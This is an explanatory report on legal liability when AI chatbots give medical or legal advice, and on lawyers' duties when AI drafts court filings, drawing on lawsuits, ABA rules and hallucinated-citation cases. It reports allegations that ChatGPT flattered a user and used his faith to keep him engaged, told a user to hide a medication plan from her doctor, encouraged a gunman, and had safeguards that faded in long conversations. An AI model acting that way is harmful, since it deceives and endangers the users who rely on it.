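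The official reason for licensing is consumer protection, and Dela Torre's case supports it. She had a lawyer who gave her the right answer, although she is often described as someone the legal system had left without help. ChatGPT made her worse off by persuading her to distrust that answer. It also harmed the insurer, but laws that protect clients from bad lawyers were not designed to limit an opponent's legal bills. The insurer's $300,000 comes to about $3,300 for each of the roughly 90 documents, and each document probably took Dela Torre a few minutes to produce.

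Most people who ask a chatbot about the law have no lawyer, so the fair comparison is between the chatbot and no help at all. Someone sued over a $1,500 debt, for example, often files no answer and loses automatically, and even a mediocre chatbot could prevent that by telling them to reply on time. The history of the licensing laws also gives some reason to suspect that they were meant partly to protect lawyers from competition. By Kalish's account, the earliest Illinois cases were about protecting litigants from ignorant representatives, but lawyers faced new competition from corporations in the late 1800s, and the 1917 act dates from the period that followed.

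The benefits and risks are more evenly balanced in medicine. A court checks a legal argument before it takes effect, and a judge threw out Dela Torre's motion within weeks, but nobody checks a dose that a patient takes at home. A person who cannot afford a doctor may still benefit from a chatbot that recognises the signs of a stroke and advises him to call an ambulance, and a law that forbade any answer specific to his symptoms would lead to deaths. But a shortage of doctors doesn't justify letting a chatbot adjust his insulin without evidence that it does so safely.

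False credentials deserve no such allowance. They don't improve the help a poor patient gets, and they make it harder for him to judge how far to trust it. States could strictly enforce a ban on them without deciding what counts as advice. Courts can contain the other harm. The federal court for northern New York and Alaska's state courts have introduced their own chatbots to guide people through procedure, and a judge can require a litigant who floods the court to get permission before filing anything more. Such an order against Dela Torre would have spared Nippon most of its costs and left ChatGPT available to everyone else in Illinois with a legal question.

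## Can an unlicensed AI company be held to a professional's standard of care?

Licensing laws determine who may give medical or legal advice, but usually not who must pay when unlicensed advice injures someone. No American court appears to have held an AI company to the standard of a doctor, therapist or lawyer. An old rule of negligence would allow a court to do so, especially when a chatbot claims to be a professional. But most people suing over a chatbot's advice have argued mainly that the chatbot is a defective product.

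### What users allege

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in July 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he had a bowel disorder and chronic prostatitis, and doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms. When he asked ChatGPT about a numb thigh in October 2024, its answer included advice to see a healthcare provider, but such advice allegedly became rarer as his conversations grew longer. ChatGPT offered him a treatment plan, diagnosed dysautonomia (a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure) and encouraged him to stay in a recliner and move little. It suggested that his dizzy spells would not be serious until he had at least eight more.

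In July 2025 Winters asked ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and it called it "not something dangerous". Within a day, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. Winters said his doctors thought a lack of movement had probably caused the clots. According to ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care. The company added that treating chatbots as the only explanation for people's medical decisions oversimplifies the problem. It had retired the model he used, GPT-4o, in February 2026.

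Two other suits each allege that ChatGPT's advice about drugs caused a user's death. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died in 2025 after combining Xanax, alcohol and kratom, a plant-based drug. His parents allege that ChatGPT advised him to take Xanax for nausea caused by the kratom, according to Pain News Network's *Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT’s ‘Unlicensed Practice of Medicine’ Led to Teen’s Death*. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it was working to improve ChatGPT's safety. The second suit concerns a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, whose parents allege that she followed ChatGPT's plan for stopping her epilepsy medicine. ynet's *Don't Tell the Doctor* (Gueta, 2026) reports their claim that the chatbot told her to hide the plan from her doctor and continue it after she began having seizures. OpenAI said that newer versions are better at recognising when a user needs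 urgent attention.

A California court has grouped Winters's suit with others under the name "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*. The plaintiffs mostly plead product liability. No court appears to have ruled on whether the 2026 claims about medical advice can go to trial.

### Claiming a profession's skill

The closest existing rule is section 299A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's earlier summary of injury law. Under this rule, anyone who undertakes to provide a profession's services must use the skill and knowledge that its members normally have. The rule does not mention a licence. People who claim greater skill must live up to the claim. Fine (1995) held this for a Wisconsin appeals court in *Duffey Law Office, S.C. v. Tank Transport, Inc*, a case about a lawyer who claimed special expertise. People who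 make clear that they have less skill need only use the skill they claimed.

The rule would fit a chatbot like Emilie, the Character.AI "doctor of psychiatry" in Pennsylvania's licensing suit, very well. If a depressed user had been injured by following Emilie's advice, a lawyer could argue that the company had offered a psychiatrist's services and should be held to a psychiatrist's standard of care.

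ChatGPT is a harder case because OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a doctor. Winters could answer that it did a doctor's work when it interpreted his test results, named a disease and wrote a treatment plan. OpenAI could cite ChatGPT's early advice to see a healthcare provider as a clear statement that it had less skill than a doctor. But a warning given in response to a question about a numb thigh did little to qualify an assurance about groin pain nine months later, particularly if other warnings had stopped by then.

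Courts have been reluctant to create new kinds of malpractice for software. In *Chatlos v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal judge refused to recognise "computer malpractice" by a company that sold business computers. The plaintiff wanted the court to treat selling and servicing computers as a profession. A patient suing over a chatbot can rely on medicine, which is already a profession. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018), Maruerite Gerstner proposed that sellers of "expert systems", early AI programs that applied rules taken from specialists, should meet the standard of an expert, or at least of a professional.

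For mental-health advice in California, the main obstacle is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, aged 24, killed himself after pastors at his church counselled him. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The state's supreme court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no general duty to refer a suicidal person to one. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot is at most a counsellor of this kind. However, the court relied partly on the legislature's decision to exempt clergy from licensing, and California has given AI companies no such exemption. The court also worried about discouraging churches and volunteers from helping people in distress, which is a weaker reason to protect a company that sells subscriptions.

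The choice of standard could change the result of a case. ArentFox Schiff describes an Oxford study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, in which more than 1,200 people used chatbots to decide what to do about a medical problem described to them. They chose correctly less than half the time, no better than with a Google search. The chatbots diagnosed 94 per cent of cases correctly when researchers gave them the full details directly. Users had left out symptoms, and the chatbots had failed to ask about them. A technology company could cite the 94 per cent to defend its product, but a doctor could not rely on a similar figure because a competent doctor asks about missing symptoms.

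In his complaint, Winters measures OpenAI against a "reasonably prudent technology company" rather than a doctor. His lawyers can therefore concentrate on OpenAI's testing, design and warnings without first having to persuade a judge that ChatGPT undertook to practise medicine.

### Does breaking a licensing law prove negligence?

Winters also argues that OpenAI practised medicine without a licence and that a court should therefore presume it was negligent. The main authority against him is a New York case, *Brown v. Shyne* (1926). In 1923 a woman went to an unlicensed chiropractor for laryngitis. He treated her by pressing on her spine and twisting her neck, and after the ninth visit she became partly paralysed. The trial judge told jurors they could treat his lack of a licence as some evidence of negligence, and they awarded her $10,000.

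New York's highest court ordered a new trial. It reasoned that a licence gives nobody extra skill, so the chiropractor's failure to get one had not injured the patient. Only careless or unskilled treatment could have injured her, and she had to prove that it did. One judge dissented, finding it strange to hold the chiropractor to a licensed doctor's standard when the legislature had forbidden him to practise at all.

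The court in *151 N.E. 197* also wrote that anyone who offers treatment must be as skilled and careful as lawful practitioners, which makes the ruling less helpful to AI companies than it first appears. Section 299A has the same rule, and it would help a user who can show that a competent doctor would have given different advice.

New York's legislature soon softened the other half of the ruling with a 1926 statute that made the lack of a certificate "presumptive evidence of a lack of skill", as the court in *Monohan v. Devinny* noted. The state still has a similar rule for unlicensed medical practice that causes injury. If a New York court found that ChatGPT had practised medicine, OpenAI would have to produce evidence that it had been careful.

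California's presumption of negligence for breaking a safety law applies only if the law was meant to protect people like the claimant, and a defendant can rebut it by showing that it acted reasonably. Winters could argue that ChatGPT could never have obtained a licence, so obeying the law would have meant giving him no medical advice. The court in *Brown* rejected a similar argument because the law is meant to prevent unskilled treatment, and a claimant must show that such treatment caused the injury. A California court need not follow *Brown*, but it may well find the reasoning persuasive.

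Winters also relies on California's AB 489, which forbids AI systems to imply that a licensed human is giving the advice. But he fell ill in July 2025, the law took effect in January 2026, and courts normally apply a new statute only to later conduct. Sam Nelson's parents plead a claim under the same law, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, although he died before it took effect. Winters's examples are weak in any case. They concern ChatGPT's use of his medical history and its confident tone, which is much less likely to break AB 489 than a false licence number.

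### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability claims don't require a court to decide whether anyone practised a profession. The leading ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about design defects but not for claims about the ideas or expression in its conversations.

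Garcia's case never reached a jury. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, settled with five families in January 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff. No appeals court has reviewed the ruling, so it doesn't bind other courts.

Bad medical advice is hard to place on either side of the judge's line. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled for the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* after two readers relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court held that product liability did not cover the ideas in a book. ChatGPT's statement that groin pain was probably harmless seems similar to the advice in that book, but a system that warns users less often as a conversation gets longer seems more like a defective product.

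Winters's lawyers describe nearly everything as a design problem, including the fading warnings, the flattery and the lack of an automatic stop in an emergency. OpenAI may object that these are really complaints about content. But the design claim still fairly describes what OpenAI controls. Its staff chose how to train and test the model that produced the sentence about his groin, though none of them wrote the sentence itself.

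Users who sue over a defective design usually have to show that a safer design was available. California's law is more favourable to them. Once a user there shows that a design caused an injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Winters wants ChatGPT to refuse to diagnose or treat anyone. Suppose that, in every million health conversations, this rule would prevent 10 serious injuries but stop 30 people from learning that they needed urgent care. OpenAI could then justify allowing diagnosis. It would be harder for OpenAI to justify a model that failed to ask a man with dizzy spells and groin pain whether he had been sitting still for weeks.

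Product liability is much less useful for bad legal advice, because it generally covers injury and property damage, not financial loss alone. A tenant who loses her home after a chatbot gives her the wrong deadline would need a claim based on negligence or misrepresentation. *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests that a developer could be liable for negligent misrepresentation if its product presents invented cases as though it had retrieved them from a database and doesn't warn users to check them. If the product labels the cases as unverified, the main responsibility shifts to a lawyer who files them unchecked. But a tenant, unlike a lawyer, has no legal database and little idea how to check. A professional standard would therefore add more protection for users of legal apps than for users of medical ones.

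### A duty to warn

Some professional duties go beyond giving competent advice. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. A therapist can often meet this duty by warning the victim or the police.

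OpenAI faces a similar argument over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

OpenAI has good precedent for arguing that it had no duty to warn anyone about the gunman. *Tarasoff* depends on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and in 1991 a Florida appeals court refused to adopt its rule even for psychiatrists. Florida has since required psychiatrists to report certain specific threats to the police, but an AI company is not a psychiatrist. OpenAI's argument is weaker against the claim that ChatGPT itself encouraged the gunman, because people generally have a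 duty not to make a danger worse.

A broad duty to warn would also produce many false reports. If 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users were planning violence, a detector that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 other users would report 90 dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless ones. A narrower duty would be more workable, such as one that applies only after an employee has read a conversation and found a serious threat against an identifiable person. At that point the company would know about as much as the psychologist in Tarasoff did.

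A company can also take on a duty voluntarily. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim for "negligent undertaking". Advocate Magazine's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant* explains that in California, someone who begins to provide a service that others need for their protection must provide it with reasonable care. If OpenAI tells parents it will alert them when a teenager is in danger, and they watch less closely as a result, this claim could succeed where a claim based on *Tarasoff* would not. But a company could reduce its legal risk by promising less.

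### Loyalty and confidentiality

Lawyers must put their clients' interests ahead of their own, and doctors owe patients a similar loyalty. A lawyer who secretly takes a commission for recommending an investment may have to give up the commission even if the client lost nothing. Ordinary businesses owe their customers no such duty. Winters alleges that ChatGPT used his religious faith to keep him talking. A therapist who did that to sell more sessions would clearly be disloyal, but a technology company that did it would probably be breaking the law only if the conduct was deceptive, unfair or unreasonably dangerous.

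The law professor Jack Balkin has proposed treating some digital companies as "information fiduciaries", with a duty of loyalty in how they use the personal information that users entrust to them. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company cannot be loyal to its users while its profits depend on exploiting their attention and data. Their objection is strongest for free chatbots that sell advertising. A subscription therapy app has less reason to act against its users' interests, though it still profits when they stay unwell and keep subscribing.

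Users can lose legal protection for what they tell a chatbot. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that prosecutors could use a defendant's exchanges with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to prepare reports about his possible defence and then sent them to his lawyers. Rakoff denied protection because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to keep the conversations and disclose them to the authorities. He left open whether the result would have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude.

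In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court protected confidential conversations with licensed psychotherapists, including social workers, from disclosure in federal court. A man who tells his therapist that he drove drunk can usually keep that conversation out of a lawsuit. If he tells ChatGPT instead, the other side may be able to demand the transcript. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) warns that people who get legal advice from chatbots are not protected by the legal profession's ethical standards and privileges.

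Holding AI companies to a professional's standard of care would not make users' conversations privileged, because privilege is a separate rule about evidence. California's AB 1979 will bring health-care chatbots under medical confidentiality law, which limits voluntary disclosure but does not provide a full privilege against a court's demand. Legislatures could create one for therapy apps, but they would then have to decide whether it also covers the general chatbots that most users confide in.

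### Section 230, causation and bankruptcy

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an online service may not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. This protects a forum when a member posts dangerous medical advice. An AI company could claim the same protection by arguing that a chatbot's answer comes from the user's prompt and from other people's writing in its training data.

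The argument that section 230 protects AI companies is weak for most answers. Section 230 doesn't cover information that a company helped to create, even in part, and a model composes new sentences. A German court used similar reasoning in May 2026, when it ordered Google to stop repeating false claims that its AI Overviews had made about some publishers. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) reports that the court found that the feature rewrites its sources into new statements. The ruling is preliminary and concerned reputations, not injuries. ArentFox Schiff describes the *Garcia* ruling as a rejection of section 230, but Character.AI's motion relied on the First Amendment and did not raise that defence. American courts have not yet settled whether section 230 covers a model's answers.

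Causation is likely to be harder to prove, especially after a suicide. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causation. They made exceptions where the defendant had caused the person's mental illness or had a special duty to protect them, as a psychiatric hospital does. Many courts now ask whether the suicide was foreseeable, which helps families who have transcripts of a user describing suicidal thoughts.

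The first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI shows how both sides use that evidence. Adam Raine was 16 when he died in 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT made him psychologically dependent on it and failed to respond properly to his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI answered that he had been having such thoughts for years and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Those messages would help OpenAI less if ChatGPT had undermined them in the same conversations. According to ArentFox Schiff, the company has acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations.

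Winters must show that with better advice he would probably have seen a doctor in time. OpenAI could cite the Oxford study to argue that he would have done no better with a search engine. But an average is weak evidence about a man who was asking whether he should go to hospital. OpenAI could also blame him for ignoring relatives who, by his own account, urged him to get medical care. If a jury awarded $2 million and assigned him 30 per cent of the fault, he would receive $1.4 million.

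A user who wins a lawsuit against a start-up may still collect very little. When a company files for bankruptcy, as Character.AI did, people with injury claims become creditors. Suppose a company's assets sell for $30 million, its secured lenders take $10 million, and everyone else is owed $200 million. A family with a $5 million claim would receive about $500,000, unless the company had insurance that covered the death. Garcia also sued Google, so she wasn't relying on Character.AI alone. OpenAI has far more money, so this is mainly a problem for users of smaller apps.

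### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, while American courts have not settled whether it is one. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if it was not careless, and that harm includes medically recognised psychological harm. A company can't avoid this liability through its terms of use.

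The directive also makes a claim easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and may presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may need to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the injury. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) warned that people harmed by therapy chatbots would struggle to prove negligence because nobody can easily see how the models work. The presumptions deal with much of that problem. The European Commission has dropped a separate directive that would have helped victims to prove negligence by AI companies.

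European courts may still have to distinguish defective products from bad information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a painful skin reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble keeps that approach for information such as the content of e-books. A chatbot company will cite the horseradish case, and an injured user will reply that a newspaper does not generate advice for each reader. The user has the better argument, because the software is meant to produce individual answers.

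The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it will rarely help a European who loses money through a chatbot's legal advice. It also doesn't create a professional standard of care, and national law still determines whether the provider was negligent.

### A professional's standard or a product's

*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* argues for extending physicians' malpractice liability to chatbots that offer medical guidance. Patients can rarely judge medical advice, whether it comes from a doctor or a chatbot. A lower standard for companies without doctors would also let a company reduce its liability by dismissing the clinicians who checked its product. Only a professional standard would clearly require a chatbot to ask the questions that a competent doctor or lawyer would ask.

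A competent doctor would often refuse to diagnose a stranger by text message. If courts held every chatbot to that standard, developers would have to block most personal questions about health, including many from people who have no doctor. Product liability allows a more flexible comparison, because a court can weigh the injuries a design causes against the help it gives across millions of users. It also fits how developers can fix a fault, by changing the model for everyone.

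Some scholars instead discuss a professional standard for the people who build AI. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) proposes starting with strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they were careful. Once AI is a more ordinary part of society, courts would apply a malpractice standard to work on which experts disagree and ordinary reasonable care where they agree. Under the malpractice standard, courts would judge care by the AI community's own customs. According to a Jotwell review, this would probably help people pushing for better design, because AI ethics principles would gain legal weight, but developers might face far more liability under ordinary reasonable care. Sharma (2025) argues that changing the standard is unlikely to reform AI development by itself and that AI engineering should become a true profession with its own institutions.

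The customs of AI developers would be a poor substitute for the standards of medicine and law. Most developers might release a health chatbot without checking whether it asks about missing symptoms, just as most tug owners in *The T. J. Hooper* had not fitted radios. The patient still needs competent medical advice, even if the chatbot met its industry's norms.

Courts could apply a professional's standard when a company offers a professional's service or lets its chatbot claim a professional's skill, and apply product liability to everything else. The general version of ChatGPT that Winters used would then mostly be treated as a product. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, is a much better candidate for the professional standard because it gives personalised advice based on users' medical records. OpenAI says that it supports medical care and does not replace it. In a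 Mount Sinai evaluation that ArentFox Schiff describes, ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of emergencies. A triage nurse with that record would have great difficulty defending a malpractice suit. OpenAI has since announced a model that it says makes far fewer factual errors about health.

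## What must lawyers and law firms do when AI drafts the work?

A law firm's duties when it uses AI are much clearer than a chatbot company's. Its lawyers hold licences, sign what they file and owe the client competent work, whoever or whatever wrote the first draft. In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national association of American lawyers, explained how these duties apply to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Courts have since dealt with hundreds of lawyers who cited cases that AI had invented, and some judges have asked who else in the firm should have caught the error.

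### Formal Opinion 512, rule by rule

The ABA writes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, and its ethics committee interprets them, but it cannot discipline anyone. Every state has adopted some version of the rules. State courts and bars enforce those versions and need not agree with the committee.

Rule 1.1 requires competence, which means a lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and can't do but doesn't have to become an expert in the technology. The committee set no fixed amount of checking. It said the amount "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task" (quoted by Vaquill, 2026, a company that sells legal data). For example, a lawyer who wants AI summaries of 500 contracts may first compare a sample of the summaries with the contracts. If the sample is accurate, the lawyer may not have to read all 500 contracts. Lawyers can't rely on a sample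 for court filings, because a single invented case can mislead a judge.

Rule 1.6, on confidentiality, covers nearly everything a lawyer learns while representing a client. Some AI tools learn from what users type, so they could reveal one client's information in an answer to someone else. The committee requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into such a tool. A standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough, because the client has to understand the particular risk.

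Rule 3.3, on candour to courts, bars lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of law and requires them to correct any they have already made. A lawyer who unknowingly cites an invented case in a brief may therefore comply with Rule 3.3 until someone points out the error, although failing to check the case is already a lapse in competence. After that, leaving the case in the brief also breaks Rule 3.3.

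Rule 1.5 requires reasonable fees. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for the time spent. If entering the facts into a tool takes 15 minutes and checking the draft takes an hour, the client pays for 75 minutes, even if the same document used to take five hours. At $400 an hour, the bill falls from $2,000 to $500. The committee also said that a flat fee may become unreasonable if AI does most of the work, and that lawyers generally can't charge a client for learning to use a tool they will use for all their clients.

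### Supervising people and choosing tools

Rule 5.1 requires a firm's partners and managers to make reasonable efforts to put measures in place that give reasonable assurance that its lawyers follow the rules. Anyone who directly supervises another lawyer must also make reasonable efforts to see that the other lawyer complies. Rule 5.3 imposes the same duties for non-lawyers, such as paralegals. Supervisors are also responsible for a breach that they ordered or approved, or that they learned about in time to limit the damage but ignored.

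The committee concluded that managers "must establish clear policies" on what AI use the firm permits, and that lawyers and staff need training in it. A partner who has never used a chatbot can therefore violate Rule 5.1 by letting associates use any chatbot they like.

Rule 5.3 fits software imperfectly because it refers to the conduct of a "person". But in 2012 the ABA changed the rule's title from non-lawyer "assistants" to non-lawyer "assistance", and the official comments now cover outside services, including companies that store client files online. The rule can therefore apply to a firm's choice of AI vendor even if the AI is not a person. The committee, drawing on the ABA's older advice about outsourcing, expects firms to check a vendor's credentials, security and confidentiality terms before relying on it.

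Lawyers still need to check the output of respected legal products. Varun Magesh and colleagues found that leading legal research tools hallucinated, giving false or unsupported answers, 17 to 33 per cent of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The tools may have improved since those tests, but in April 2026 the federal appeals court in *United States v. Farris* warned that even trusted suppliers' tools still carry this risk. The lawyer in that case had used CoCounsel, a Westlaw product.

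In most states only individual lawyers can face discipline under the supervision rules, so a bar that finds a firm's systems inadequate has to pursue the partners responsible for them. New York and New Jersey also apply these rules to the firm itself.

### How many invented citations?

The problem became famous with *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal judge in New York decided in June 2023. Lawyers for a man suing the airline over an injury cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the man's lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found bad faith and ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them, and to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. This account comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*,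 a database that the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin has kept since April 2025.

The database held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

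The total includes many cases in which no lawyer was punished. Vaquill analysed the database in October, when 1,492 of its 2,184 cases were American. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. Only 116 of the lawyers' cases recorded a professional sanction. In the 158 that recorded a sum of money, the median was $3,000.

Nobody knows how many invented citations go unnoticed. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares an earlier American count of 955 documented hallucinations with about 40 million cases filed since January 2023, which works out to one per 41,000 cases. This rate is a poor measure of the risk of using AI, because the 40 million include cases in which nobody used it, and the 955 include only errors that somebody caught.

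Lawyers must verify citations whether or not they use AI. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer denied that generative AI had written the passage but couldn't explain where the cases came from. Because that duty applies either way, the court referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel without determining their source. A tracker run by Axis Intelligence still listed the case as an AI incident, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026).

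Charlotin's quarterly figures have fallen this year, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He largely credits better AI models, though some of the decline may only reflect delays in decisions reaching him. The errors are also changing. In February the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that they now often appear as false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A real case cited for a point it doesn't support is harder to catch, because it passes any check that only confirms the case exists.

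### Who should have caught the error?

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, two firms represented a homeowner against her insurer. A lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools to produce an outline for a brief and sent it to lawyers at K&L Gates, who copied its research into the brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. The K&L Gates lawyers didn't know the outline came from AI and didn't ask. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist, according to the order from the US District Court for the Central District of California (2025).

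Michael Wilner, a retired judge the court had appointed to handle the parties' dispute over documents, emailed the lawyers about two cases he couldn't find. They deleted those two and sent the brief back with about half a dozen other AI errors still in it. Wilner called the episode "a collective debacle". He ordered the firms to pay $31,100 but didn't penalize any individual lawyer.

Two months later, Judge Anna Manasco of the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama did the reverse in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025). The firm Butler Snow was defending the state's former prisons commissioner against a prisoner's lawsuit, and one of its lawyers added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without checking them. Manasco removed three lawyers from the case, reprimanded them publicly, referred them to the bar and made them disclose the order to all their clients. One of the three, the practice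 group leader, had not used ChatGPT, but the motions went out under his name and he had not checked the citations either.

Judge Manasco spared Butler Snow from sanctions because it had "acted reasonably in its efforts to prevent this misconduct" (ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*). Since June 2023 the firm had required written approval for AI use and independent verification of the results, according to Legal AI Governance. Manasco cited the firm's repeated warnings as a reason why a fine and a reprimand were not enough for the lawyers who ignored the policy (Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025)).

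Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed a brief with quotations that did not exist, then tried to correct it by removing the quotation marks. He had to pay $2,500 personally, while his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, paid nothing.

Judges are right to give firms credit for real precautions, because that gives firms more reason to take them. But writing a policy takes little effort, and a firm that never checks whether its lawyers follow the policy has done little to meet Rule 5.1's requirement of reasonable efforts. The firm could, for instance, have someone check a random sample of citations each month before the briefs are filed.

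The English High Court put more pressure on managers in its June 2025 decision in *Ayinde*, which combined two cases. In the first, a barrister in training cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against a London council. In the second, a solicitor relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court referred the barrister and the solicitors in both cases to their regulators. It found the barrister's conduct serious enough for contempt proceedings but did not begin them, partly because of doubts about how others had trained and supervised her. It also told heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and warned that judges in future cases would ask whether they had.

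English regulators can also discipline a firm more easily than most American bars can. The Solicitors Regulation Authority authorises both firms and individual solicitors, and it can fine either.

The problem has continued in Britain since *Ayinde*. A barrister's tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The next month, the *Guardian* reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court, apparently after an internet search returned an AI answer (quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*, 2026). The European Court of Human Rights has banned a Romanian lawyer over a submission full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*).

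### Sanctions, discipline and damages

A lawyer who files an invented case may face a court sanction, bar discipline and a malpractice suit, and each has its own test.

| | Court sanction | Bar discipline | Malpractice suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The judge or the opponent | The regulator, often after a judge's referral | The client |
| What they must show | A breach of court rules, or bad faith | A breach of a professional rule | Negligence that caused the client a loss |
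| Who can be liable | Lawyers and firms | Usually individual lawyers | Lawyers and firms |
| Usual result | A fine, the opponent's costs, a rejected filing | A reprimand, suspension or loss of the licence | Damages, often through a settlement |

Honesty after the error affects both professional discipline and court sanctions. Colorado suspended a lawyer for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve, after he noticed fake cases before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit imposed a $2,500 sanction and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had accepted responsibility.

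The client in *Lacey* got nothing from the sanctions. The firms paid the $31,100 to State Farm, the company she was suing. Wilner also refused to consider her briefs or to order State Farm to produce the documents she wanted. He recognised that she would bear the result of her lawyers' mistake even though she was "clearly not at fault".

To recover that loss, a client has to sue for malpractice. Breach would be easy to prove, since no competent lawyer cites cases that don't exist. Courts may also treat a violation of the Model Rules as evidence of negligence, though a violation does not by itself make a lawyer liable to a client. Causation is much harder to prove, because the client usually has to prove a "case within a case" by showing that with competent work she would have done better in the original dispute and could have collected the money.

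If Lacey sued her former lawyers, she could easily show that their brief caused her to lose the motion. She would also have to show that a proper brief would have won it, which Wilner never decided, and that the documents would have led to a larger payment from State Farm. Wilner did remark that the hallucinations "weren't too far off the mark" on the substance of the law, which would help her argue that a competent lawyer could have made the same points with real cases. She would still have to prove what was in documents she had never seen.

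Clients with weak cases face a worse problem. If a lawyer's fake citations ruin a $1 million appeal that had a 20 per cent chance of success, the client can't show that competent work would more likely than not have won. In most states, the client would therefore recover nothing for the lost appeal, but might still get the lawyer's fees refunded. Many states also require convicted defendants to get the conviction overturned, or prove their innocence, before they can win a malpractice suit against their defence lawyer.

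Other AI mistakes are easier to connect to a loss. If a tool calculates the wrong filing deadline and the client loses a strong claim for $500,000, the main remaining question is whether the opponent could have paid. Charlotin's database would not include the resulting malpractice claim if it settled privately.

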